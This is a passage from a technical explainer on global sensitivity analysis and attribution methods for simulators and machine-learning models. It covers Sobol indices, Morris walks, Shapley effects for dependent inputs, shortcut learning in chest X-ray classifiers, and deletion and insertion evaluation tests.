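| A₁ | (−0.2, 0.5, −0.5) | −1.2 | 0.245 | 2 |
| A₂ | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.645 |
| A₃ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) | 1 | 1.125 | 0.02 |

Over many rows, the differences from A average 1/3, 16/9 and 16/9, and the differences from B average 16/9, 19/9 and 19/9. Dividing by 19/9 gives the indices.

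A single row gives a very noisy estimate. With N = 1,000, or 5,000 runs in total, the standard error is about 0.05 for the total index of x2 and 0.006 for that of x1, if the variance is known. Making these errors ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. The first-order index of x2 also has a standard error of about 0.05. Its true value is zero, so about half of all estimates would be negative, which confuses people who expect a share of variance, since a share can't be negative.

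Kozlova and Yeomans recommend replacing random draws with quasi-random ones, which place each new point based on the earlier ones and so cover the cube more evenly. Some researchers instead use a great many runs. *Cardiovascular function changes following lung resection* analyzes a model of the heart and lungs with five inputs, using 3,670,016 sets of values, which matches N(d + 2) with N = 524,288.

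Each row of a hybrid table differs from the corresponding row of A in a single input, so the scheme is a one-at-a-time design repeated from N random starting points. The traditional practice was flawed because it used only one starting point.

### The Morris method

If a simulator takes an hour per run, 5,000 runs are out of the question. In 1991 Max Morris published a cheaper method for finding out which inputs matter at all. It uses *elementary effects*. The elementary effect of an input is the change in output when that input takes a finite step Δ, divided by the step:

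EEᵢ = [f(x with xᵢ + Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

Unlike a derivative, this measures a large change, since Δ is often more than half of the input's range. The method collects elementary effects along random walks. A walk starts at a random point and moves each input once, in random order, leaving each input at its new value when the next one moves. For example:

| Step | Input (x1, x2, x3) | Output | Elementary effect |
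|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | |
| Raise x2 by 1 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 for x2 |
| Raise x1 by 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 for x1 |
| Lower x3 by 1 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 2 for x3 |

A walk takes d + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input, because each step starts from the run that ended the previous step. Analysts typically use between 4 and 15 walks. They summarize each input's effects by their mean, the mean of their absolute values, and their standard deviation.

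For the worked function, the elementary effect of x1 is always 1. That of x2 is 4·x3, whatever the size of the step, and that of x3 is 4·x2. If the points are uniform over the cube, the summaries are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Spread | 0 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The mean for x2 is zero because its effects cancel. In the walk above, x3 was 0.5 when x2 moved, and the effect was 2. In a walk where x3 is −0.5 when x2 moves, the effect is −2. SmoothGrad and LIME gave x2 a score of zero at the origin for the same reason. Morris used the mean and the spread together, so a careful reader would see from x2's spread of 2.31 that it matters. Francesca Campolongo and colleagues later added the mean absolute value of the effects, which ranks the inputs correctly by itself.

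The signed mean is still worth reporting because it keeps the direction of the effect. If the mean and the mean absolute value are equal, as for x1, every sampled step pushed the output the same way. When the mean is much smaller, the direction depends on where the step starts.

A large spread in an input's elementary effects is harder to interpret because it can come from an interaction with other inputs or from a curved response to that input alone. The function 4·x1² has no interactions, but its elementary effects vary because its slope changes with x1.

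With ten walks, or 40 runs, the mean absolute effect of x2 has a standard error of about 0.37. That is usually precise enough to rank x2 above x1, and it takes less than a hundredth of the 5,000 runs used for Sobol indices. The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their ranking. Morris's original design picks points from a coarse grid, and with four levels per input the mean absolute effect of x2 would be 2.67 instead of 2. The effects also aren't shares of the variance, so they can't show that x2 and x3 account for 84% of it.

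For this reason many analysts use Morris walks to discard unimportant inputs and then compute Sobol indices for the rest. *What parameters really matter?* ran a Morris analysis on all the inputs of models that predict the risk pesticides pose to aquatic life, then applied the Sobol method to four inputs that had proved sensitive.

### Two simulators

Lu, Saló-Salgado and Juanes (2025), in *Lithological Controls on the Permeability of Geologic Faults*, analyzed one simulator both ways. It estimates how easily fluids pass through a geological fault, which matters for storing carbon dioxide underground. In one of their setups, the fault cuts through one layer rich in clay and two layers of sand. The six inputs are:

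| Input | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Clay fraction of the clay layer | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Clay fraction of each of the two sand layers | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Angle of the fault | 50° to 80° | 65° |
| Depth at which the fault formed | 200 to 1,000 m | 600 m |
| Greatest depth of burial | 1,000 to 3,000 m | 2,000 m |

Lu and colleagues first moved each input to the ends of its range while holding the others at their central values. The greatest depth of burial had by far the largest effect, and the angle of the fault had almost none. Some clay fractions had a larger effect in one direction than the other. This shows only that the response to that one input is curved, though Lu and colleagues took it as a hint of interactions.

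The global analysis required much more computation. The arrangement of clay and sand inside a fault is partly random, so each set of inputs needs about 1,000 flow simulations. With N = 5,000 and six inputs, the two-table scheme would have needed 8 × 5,000 = 40,000 sets of inputs, or about 40 million simulations. Lu and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate the flow simulation and ran the network. Like the local analysis, the global one separated dominant inputs from negligible ones. It also found significant interactions between inputs, which the local analysis could not detect.

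Interactions matter less in some simulators. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard simulator of lithium-ion batteries with 24 inputs, including the thickness of each electrode and the size of its particles. Most of the input ranges come from the spread of values in a database of published battery models. The output is the battery's voltage at 601 moments of a simulated car journey. To get one index per input, the paper adds up the variance that the input causes at each moment and divides the sum by the total variance over all moments, so moments when the voltage hardly varies with the inputs get little weight.

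One analysis used 10,000 runs and another used 70,000, both with fitted polynomials. Four properties of the positive electrode caused almost all the variance: its thickness, porosity, particle radius and maximum lithium content. The gap between an input's first-order and total indices was generally below 0.1, so interactions played a small part, and a one-at-a-time analysis might have found the same four inputs.

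It would have been less reliable for the others. To compare the weaker inputs, Zonta and colleagues divided the 24 into six groups and varied one group at a time, repeating the analysis with the remaining inputs fixed at 30 different combinations of values. For some inputs, such as the starting concentration of the electrolyte, the standard deviation of the index across the 30 analyses exceeded its mean. A conventional study would have used only one combination and reported only one of these 30 results.

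Zonta and colleagues also checked whether inputs with low scores really are safe to ignore. They took a battery with known properties, gave its least important inputs random values, and measured the average error in the voltage, which is normally between 3.5 and 4 volts:

| Inputs with random values | Average error |
|---|---|
| 3 least important | 11 millivolts |
| 5 least important | 17 millivolts |
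| 7 least important | 54 millivolts |

This is a good test because it compares the indices with the effects of actual large changes. It also shows that the small effects of individual inputs can add up. Zonta and colleagues warn that a different journey or different input ranges could produce a different ranking.

### What variance leaves out

Sobol indices do not show whether an input raises or lowers the output. Replacing x1 with −x1 in the worked function leaves all of them unchanged. In the bank's model, income would have the same index whether a higher income helped or hurt applicants.

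Sobol indices also don't show the shape of an effect. Replacing x1 with a step that jumps from −0.58 to 0.58 as x1 passes zero leaves every index the same, because the step has the same variance as x1. But a small rise in x1 now usually does nothing, except when x1 starts just below zero, where it can change the output by more than 1.

Rare outcomes can also depend on an input with a small index. The worked function's output exceeds 4 in about 0.3% of cases. The product 4·x2·x3 is never more than 4, so the output can exceed 4 only when x1 is positive, even though x1 accounts for only 16% of the variance. If an output above 4 means that a dam fails, keeping x1 at zero or below would prevent the failure, so x1 deserves more attention than its index alone would justify.

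*Distribution-based indices*, also called moment-independent indices, replace the variance with the whole distribution of outputs. A common version, due to Emanuele Borgonovo, is

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | xᵢ)| dy ]

Here p(y) is the probability density of the output when all inputs vary, and p(y | xᵢ) is its density when xᵢ is fixed. Half the area between the two curves is 0 if fixing xᵢ doesn't change the density and 1 if the curves don't overlap. The index is the average of this half-area over all values of xᵢ.

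This index detects x2 without a total index. If x2 is fixed at 0, the output equals x1 and lies between −1 and 1. When all inputs vary, 45% of outputs lie outside that interval, and half the area between the two curves is 0.45. Fixing x2 changes the spread of the outputs, but its first-order Sobol index is zero because fixing it doesn't change their average.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, the 2017 preprint of the review by Saltelli and colleagues, sets four requirements for a good method. It should account for each input's range and distribution, vary the other inputs at the same time, work for any model, and be able to treat a group of inputs as one. The preprint lists both variance-based and distribution-based measures among those that meet these requirements. Distribution-based measures suit outputs with several peaks or long tails, for which variance is a poor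 summary. But Kozlova and Yeomans find their values less intuitive, because they are distances between distributions rather than shares of a total.

The area between the curves doesn't solve all the problems of variance, because it has no direction and an outcome with a probability of 0.3% contributes little to it.

For thresholds and rare outcomes, *Monte Carlo filtering* is more direct. The analyst runs the model on random inputs, splits the runs by whether the output crossed the threshold, and compares each input's values in the two groups. A standard comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the worked function, about 2.4% of outputs exceed 3. Among those runs, x1 averages about 0.5 instead of 0, and x2 and x3 are always either above 0.5 or below −0.5. The test would detect a difference for all three inputs. A scatter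 plot of x2 against x3 would also show that they always have the same sign in those runs, which the test would not detect because it compares one input at a time.

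## Choosing realistic changes when inputs depend on one another

A global result depends on the range of each input and on which combinations of inputs occur. Zhu and Apley (2025) note in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that users can often control a simulator's inputs independently, so varying each input independently over its own range suits many simulators. Even then, some combinations may be impossible. For example, a geological fault can't form deeper than it was ever buried. The ranges Lu and colleagues chose happen to avoid this problem because the maximum formation depth and the minimum burial depth are both 1,000 m. Owen and Prieur (2016) point out in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that in engineering problems, safety and cost limits often rule out some combinations within the inputs' individual ranges.

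For models trained on images, text or records, varying each feature independently within its own range produces mostly off-distribution inputs. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so independent pixels look like static, and words drawn independently seldom form a sentence. For records, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status among the records creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. SensX, a global method for neural networks, has a rule for setting the width of each range, but such rules don't restore these links between features.

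Hooker and Mentch tested how this affects *permutation importance*, which shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's error grows. They generated 2,000 records with ten features, two of them strongly correlated, and a target that depended linearly on the features. For random forests and neural networks trained on these records, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient 20% larger. The ranking was correct for linear regression, and for all three kinds of model when the features were independent.

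A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depends only on x1, but x2 is correlated with x1. Where there are data, a random forest's predictions follow x1. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other is low, each tree reuses an average from a neighboring corner, so the forest's predictions depend on both features. Shuffling moves many records into those corners. The resulting importance of x2 is a real property of the forest, but it comes from inputs that would rarely occur.

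### The worked function with tied inputs

Suppose x3 always equals x2 in the data. The example function x1 + 4·x2·x3 then becomes x1 + 4·x2², which never falls below −1. A design that samples the inputs independently produces outputs as low as −5, and 23% of its outputs are below −1. If an output below −1 meant a failure, the analyst would report a 23% failure rate for a system that never fails in use.

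The variance of 4·x2² is 64/45 and that of x1 is 1/3, so x1's share of the variance is 0.19. The definitions of the Sobol indices still apply, but the results for x2 and x3 reverse:

| | | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | First-order | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |
| | Total | 0.158 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| x3 = x2 | First-order | 0.190 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| | Total | 0.190 | 0 | 0 |

Because x2 and x3 are tied, x2 determines the whole product, so its first-order index is high, but its total index is zero because x2 can't vary once x3 is fixed. A total index of zero therefore no longer means that an analyst can fix the input at any value. Fixing x2 at 0 while x3 varies would reduce the function to x1 and remove 81% of the variance.

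The two-table method of estimating the indices also fails. If one table has x2 = x3 = 0.5 and the other has x2 = x3 = −0.5, the hybrid row has x2 = −0.5 and x3 = 0.5, which never occurs. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains that combining parts of two random inputs gives another valid random input only if the parts are independent. Its solution is to draw the replacement values conditionally on the values that stay.

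### Sampling realistic combinations

Conditional sampling uses only combinations of feature values that occur. In the tied example, if x3 stays at 0.5, x2 must also be 0.5. In real data, few records share the exact values of several features, so conditional sampling requires estimating the conditional distribution, which differs for each set of features held fixed.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proposes four ways to do this for KernelSHAP. In simulations with 3 and 10 features, the estimates were closer to the true conditional Shapley values than the original KernelSHAP's. These results show that the estimation can work in small problems, but not that conditional values are the right ones to use. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes regression as an alternative to sampling. One version trains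 a second network to predict the model's average output when some features are missing. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), training that network is even harder than training the original model.

Even with better estimation, conditional sampling can make important features look unimportant if they are correlated, since each is nearly redundant once the other is known. The zeros for x2 and x3 in the table are an extreme case. Zhu and Apley consider this problem as serious as running the model on unrealistic inputs, especially if people could later control the correlated features separately.

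Taufiq and colleagues propose restricting changes to dense regions of the data. Their method draws the missing features independently, discards combinations outside those regions, and averages the model's output over the rest. A classifier trained to recognize off-distribution inputs can identify which combinations to discard. The method avoids estimating the conditional distributions, but the scores depend on the classifier's threshold for rejecting inputs.

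This method fails when x2 and x3 must be exactly equal, because independent draws of the two are never equal. It works when they can differ slightly. For example, if the region allows a gap of 0.1, holding x2 at 1 leaves x3 between 0.9 and 1, so the output averages 3.8, close to the average of 4 when the two are equal.

A tight border also gives credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs x1, and the data also contain an unused feature x4 that stays within 0.1 of x1. When both equal 1, the method of Taufiq and colleagues gives x1 a score of 0.525 and x4 a score of 0.475. They criticize conditional Shapley values for the same fault. A wider border reduces this misplaced credit but allows less realistic inputs.

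Some links between features are exact rules. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes these rules from the database that supplied the records. In the paper's example, a model rejects a 35-year-old loan applicant, and KernelSHAP gives the top score, 0.23, to the applicant's life stage. KernelSHAP calculates this score by running the model on impossible records, such as one of a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". When RelShap enforces the rule that age determines life stage, life stage scores zero and age ranks first.

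Such rules exclude impossible combinations but not unlikely ones. Some may also hold only because the table is small. For example, in an optional mode, setting the age to 35 also fixes the applicant's employment and total transactions, because only one applicant in the table is 35. Lee and colleagues let users inspect the rules and choose which to apply.

### Dividing the variance among dependent inputs

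Shapley effects apply the Shapley value to variance. The value of a set of inputs is the share of the output variance that it explains, Var(E[f | x_S]) / Var(f). Each input's effect is the average amount it adds to this share over all orders of adding the inputs. In the tied function, whichever of x2 and x3 comes first adds 0.81 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so the Shapley effects are 0.19 for x1 and 0.405 each for x2 and x3.

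Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1, even when the inputs are dependent. Owen and Prieur prove that two inputs get equal effects if each determines the other. This is reasonable when the data give no way to tell the inputs apart, but it can hide why they share the credit. With independent inputs, the effects are 0.158, 0.421 and 0.421, almost the same as for the tied function, although x2 and x3 now share credit because they interact rather than because they are dependent. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, note that the effects combine interaction and dependence.

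An input that barely affects the function can also get a large Shapley effect. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the example x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, where x3 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 and a Shapley effect of 0.20. The paper builds on an alternative called *proportional marginal effects*, which weights some orders more than others. The weights depend on how much explained variance disappears when inputs are removed, so an input that others can replace gets little credit. This lowers the score of x3 to 0.0000005.

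The alternative doesn't help with exact copies, because the data can't show which copy the function uses. For the tied function, it again gives 0.19, 0.405 and 0.405.

Grouping dependent inputs avoids dividing the credit between them. Treating x2 and x3 as one input gives indices of 0.19 for x1 and 0.81 for the pair. Iooss and Prieur find this unsatisfactory when someone needs to know about the individual inputs. Grouping also requires groups that are independent of one another, which may not exist in an image, where each pixel depends on its neighbors.

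Zhu and Apley's own method takes small steps near real records and adds up their effects along paths through the data. In the tied function, the slope in x2 is 4·x3, which equals 4·x2 wherever there are data, so the accumulated effect of x2 is 2·x2². The accumulated effect of x3 is the same, and the two sum to the full 4·x2². For a linear function, a feature's importance depends only on its coefficient and spread, however correlated the features are. However, the scores no longer add up to the output variance.

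### Any input, or only inputs that occur

Researchers disagree about whether to explain a model as a function on any input or only on inputs that occur. Suppose three networks trained on the tied data have learned different functions. They give the same output for every real record, but independent inputs reveal the differences:

| Learned function | Total index of x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
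| x1 + 4·x2·x3 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| x1 + 4·x2² | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |
| x1 + 4·x3² | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 |

Any method that runs the networks only on inputs where x3 equals x2 must give all three the same scores.

The argument for using any input, even an unrealistic one, is that it can reveal a model's dependence on a feature that real data hide. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* also distinguishes features in the world from the numbers fed to a program. A person's age and life stage are linked, but we can change one number without changing the other. Measuring the effect on the output therefore doesn't require a theory of how the features affect each other in the world.

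The argument for using only realistic inputs is that a model may behave arbitrarily on others, which people can exploit. Taufiq and colleagues describe earlier work in which models relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real inputs. Researchers changed how these models behaved on unrealistic inputs so that Shapley values gave the feature no credit. An auditor who used those scores would have missed the discrimination.

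*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the application, and tests both. The first test uses a logistic regression that predicts which borrowers will default, and resets each applicant's features to their averages in order of score. Using interventional scores, which replace features independently, lowered the predicted risk much faster than using conditional ones. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score equals the effect of resetting that feature to its average.

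The other test used measurements of 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated response to a drug. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 because the model had used only some genes from each correlated group, and these scores spread the credit to the others. Conditional scores can also reveal that a model is using correlated features in place of a sensitive one that its developers removed.

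Ease of understanding isn't a sufficient reason to choose a method either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports that analysts found one version of Shapley values the clearest, but this version draws every missing feature separately, so it breaks even more of the links between features than ordinary interventional sampling.

Neither kind of sampling is quite right for the loan applicant. Independent sampling could double the income and leave the debt-to-income ratio unchanged. Conditional sampling draws the other features from people who already earn twice as much, and they may be older or have larger mortgages. The applicant needs to know which other features the raise would change. Some versions of Shapley values use a diagram of which features affect which, but someone has to supply it.

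The three networks are interchangeable as long as x2 and x3 stay equal. If x2 and x3 might later differ, the differences between the networks matter, and the scores for unrealistic inputs could give a useful warning.

### Generated edits and the chest X-ray case

For images, a generative model trained on real images can change thousands of pixels together realistically, if it has learned how images actually vary. An edit may still change more than the user intended, because the model also learns accidental links in the data. Some studies instead vary a few named factors of an image or prompt.

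In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used generated edits to investigate networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They copied the design of recently published systems, which took positive and negative images from different sources. Their 112,120 negative images came from one US hospital, while the 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites. Anything that distinguished the sources therefore also predicted the disease.

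The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. So did networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from a single region.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause in three steps:

1. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that show the patient's left or right side.
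2. They trained generative networks to make negative images look positive, and the reverse. The edits changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but often changed the markers and borders too. The classifiers reliably assigned the edited images to the new class.
3. They swapped the side markers between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

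The swaps are the strongest evidence that the networks used the markers. Saliency maps don't show what would happen if a marker changed, and the generated edits changed several things at once. The random patches also help rule out the possibility that the classifiers were just reacting to an unnatural edit.

Testing in new hospitals can't reveal every shortcut. Networks can predict a patient's sex from an X-ray, including in new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network that relies on sex will pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

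Later work has concentrated on checking the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one known shortcut. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. The test does not cover other shortcuts, such as side markers.

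*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that checks large image collections and suggests images for people to review. It warns that more data doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. *RoentMod* uses generated edits to find shortcuts and correct the models. It lists medical devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, as another known source of shortcuts.

### Tracing a change to a shift in the data

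The worked function can reproduce the hospital failure. Suppose a network learns x1 + 4·x2² from data in which x3 equals x2, but the correct answer is x1 + 4·x2·x3. The network makes no errors on those data. At a new site, x1 is 0.5 higher for everyone, and x2 and x3 are independent:

| Shift | Change in the network's average output | Change in its mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| x1 rises by 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
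| x2 and x3 become independent | 0 | +4.98 |

An error of 4.98 is more than twice the 2.11 from always predicting the average correct answer. But someone who monitored only the outputs would notice the harmless shift and miss the harmful one. Comparing the features one at a time wouldn't reveal the harmful shift either, because x2 and x3 each have the same distribution as before.

Attribution is harder when changes interact. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) divides the change in a model's output between two inputs by giving each feature its own effect and an equal share of every interaction that involves it. For the worked function's change from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the features receive 1, 2 and 2, the same as their SHAP scores.

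The same arithmetic can divide a change in accuracy among shifts in the data by treating each shift as a feature. But it requires data that contain some of the shifts and not others. For the new site, that would mean having records in which x1 has risen but x2 still equals x3.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, a method that divides a model's accuracy among its features. SAGE values a set of features by how much they reduce the error compared with always giving the model's average prediction, and each feature's score is its Shapley value. The paper reports that SAGE can help identify corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly.

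Comparing SAGE scores before and after a shift can show which features account for the lost accuracy. If only the link between x2 and x3 breaks, the score of x2 falls from 1.42 to −1.42, meaning that relying on x2 now makes the predictions worse. The score of x3 stays at zero because the network never uses it. These figures use independent sampling, which SAGE adopts as an approximation to conditional sampling. A reader can tell from the scores that the network fails through x2, but not that the cause is its broken link with x3. Computing them also requires correct answers for the new data, which a hospital would have only after testing its patients another way.

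## Global methods applied to every feature of one input

SAGE and Sobol indices describe a model over a whole population of inputs. Such methods can also explain the model's behavior on a single input, such as one rejected application, if the input distribution consists of altered versions of that input. Researchers have built two attribution methods this way, one from Sobol indices and one from Morris walks. Both start from one input and change many of its features at once, by large amounts.

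### Sobol attribution

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, adapted Sobol indices to image classifiers. A photograph has too many pixels to vary separately, so their method varies a coarse mask:

1. Lay an 11 by 11 grid over the image and give each of the 121 cells a random number m between 0 and 1.
2. Fade each pixel toward a baseline color, so that its new value is m times the old value plus (1 − m) times the baseline.
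3. Run the network on the faded images and estimate each cell's total index with the two-table scheme used for simulators.
4. Enlarge the 11 by 11 map of indices smoothly to the size of the image.

With 32 rows per table, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 forward passes.

The mask numbers are independent by design, so the variance splits cleanly even though neighboring pixels depend on each other. But the faded images are off-distribution, since real photographs don't have randomly dimmed squares.

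For the worked function at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0, the faded input is (m1, m2, m3). The total indices are therefore 0.10, 0.52 and 0.52, the values found earlier for inputs between 0 and 1. With a baseline of −1, they become 0.16, 0.84 and 0.84. Integrated Gradients gave x2 and x3 scores of zero with that baseline. The total indices detect both features because random masks vary them separately.

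A feature that already equals its baseline scores zero, because fading doesn't change it. If the baseline is black, a black patch scores zero even when the network relies on that patch being black. The indices are also shares, so the map can look the same whether fading moves the probability between 0 and 1 or only between 0.50 and 0.51.

Sobol indices don't show whether a cell raises or lowers the output, so Fel and colleagues offer a signed variant. It multiplies each total index by +1 if masking that cell alone lowers the output, or by −1 if masking it raises the output. Like occlusion, this variant has trouble with redundant features. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), masking either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, so both signs and both scores are zero. In a real network, masking one cell would rarely leave the output exactly unchanged, but a tiny change would still decide the sign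 of a large score.

### The pointing and deletion tests

Fel and colleagues evaluated their maps in two ways. The *pointing game* checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. They ran it on two collections of labeled photographs, Pascal VOC and COCO. These are the results for the network ResNet50:

| | VOC | COCO | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
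| Always pointing at the center | 69.6% | 27.8% | |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4% | 57.3% | 0.015 |
| RISE | 86.4% | 54.7% | 13.2 |
| Sobol attribution | 89.6% | 57.3% | 6.4 |
| Sobol attribution, signed | 86.7% | 57.5% | 6.7 |

Grad-CAM builds its map from the activations and gradients of a late layer, so it needs access to the network's internals. Sobol attribution and RISE need only the outputs. Sobol attribution outperformed RISE and took about half as long to run, but Grad-CAM did about as well as Sobol attribution and was over 400 times faster.

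The pointing game tests whether a map points to where people say the object is, but a network may use other parts of the image. The chest X-ray networks relied partly on side markers, so a map that correctly pointed to a marker would fail a test that counts only the lungs as correct. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and added a second test because of it.

The *deletion* test replaces pixels with gray, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averages the class score along the way. A lower average is better, because it means that the map found the pixels whose removal hurts most. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the results for four networks were:

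| | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Sobol attribution, first-order | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| Sobol attribution, total | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |

Total indices scored best among the methods that use only outputs, but Integrated Gradients beat them on three of the four networks. Some margins were small, and on EfficientNet RISE barely beat a random order. Occlusion did much worse than random on every network, perhaps partly because scattered gray pixels spoil the texture of the whole picture, while gray patches leave the rest of it intact.

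Fel and colleagues take the gap between total and first-order indices as evidence that interactions between regions matter. That is plausible, but sampling error probably explains some of the gap. First-order indices sum to at most 1, so over 121 cells they average at most 0.008. Estimates from 32 rows are far too noisy to rank such small numbers reliably. Total indices are easier to rank because an unimportant cell's estimate comes from small differences and so has a small error.

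Sobol attribution also converges in fewer passes than RISE. Fel and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each method's map after fewer passes and its own map after 10,000. After 1,000 passes the correlation was 0.8 for Sobol attribution and 0.65 for RISE, and after 7,000 it was 0.97 and 0.73. Because each method was compared only with itself, these correlations measure repeatability rather than accuracy. The deletion scores are more useful in practice, and on ResNet50V2 they hardly improved beyond 1,968 passes, half the default number.

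### Text, where single-word removal won

Fading has no obvious equivalent for words, so for text Fel and colleagues turned each mask number into a yes-or-no choice that kept a word if its number was above 0.5. They explained 1,000 sentences from film reviews and deleted up to 20 words from each in order of score. Lower is again better:

| | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |
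| Sobol attribution, signed | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Sobol attribution | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient method | 0.682 | 0.529 |

The simplest method performed best on both kinds of language network, BERT and the LSTM. Fel and colleagues attribute this to their masks, which removed half the words on average and so often removed the words that supported the decision. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, the masks removed far fewer words and the score on BERT improved to 0.527, about the same as for single-word removal.

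The method, the network and the sentences were the same, so the difference in results came from the input distribution. Someone who wants to know what happens when one or two words change should sample mostly inputs with one or two changed words. Masks that delete half a review show how the network behaves on heavily damaged reviews.

### What a deletion score rewards

A deletion test has an input distribution of its own, and interactions can make its verdict odd. *Insertion* is the reverse test. It starts from the baseline and restores features in order of score, so a higher average is better. For the worked function at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0:

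| Order | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x3, x1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 4, 5 | 3.00 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 1, 1, 5 | 2.33 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 1, 5 | 2.00 |

The order x2, x1, x3 is the best for deletion and the worst for insertion. Once x2 is deleted, x3 has no effect, so deleting x1 next lowers the output fastest. But the function is symmetric in x2 and x3, and a method that gives them equal scores can't place x1 between them.

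The replacement values also matter. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with different replacements, such as zeros, average colors, noise and shuffled pixels, and found that the ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement. Thomas Fel and Rémi Cadène, who helped develop Sobol attribution, co-wrote the paper.

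Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even for linear models. If the test sets features to zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible scores. If it adds uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. The two investments from earlier show why. Setting an investment to zero matters more for the first, which holds $100,000, while adding a random few cents matters more for the second, which has the higher return. A deletion test therefore partly measures whether the method and the test change the input in the same way. Sobol attribution probably scored better because it fades pixels toward a constant color and the test replaces them with one.

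Insertion rankings changed less with the replacement, but this stability comes from a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still strongly off-distribution, so a method scores well mostly by first inserting the pixels that bring the image back on-distribution. Fel and colleagues had already preferred deletion because the first few inserted pixels count disproportionately. Picard and colleagues also found that none of the existing replacements they tried removed information without producing off-distribution images.

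When part of an image is deleted to test an attribution method, the shape of the deleted region can still reveal what was there. A network may recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole, for example. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this shape strongly affects the test results. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that the usual tests often do a poor job of distinguishing valid attribution maps from random ones.

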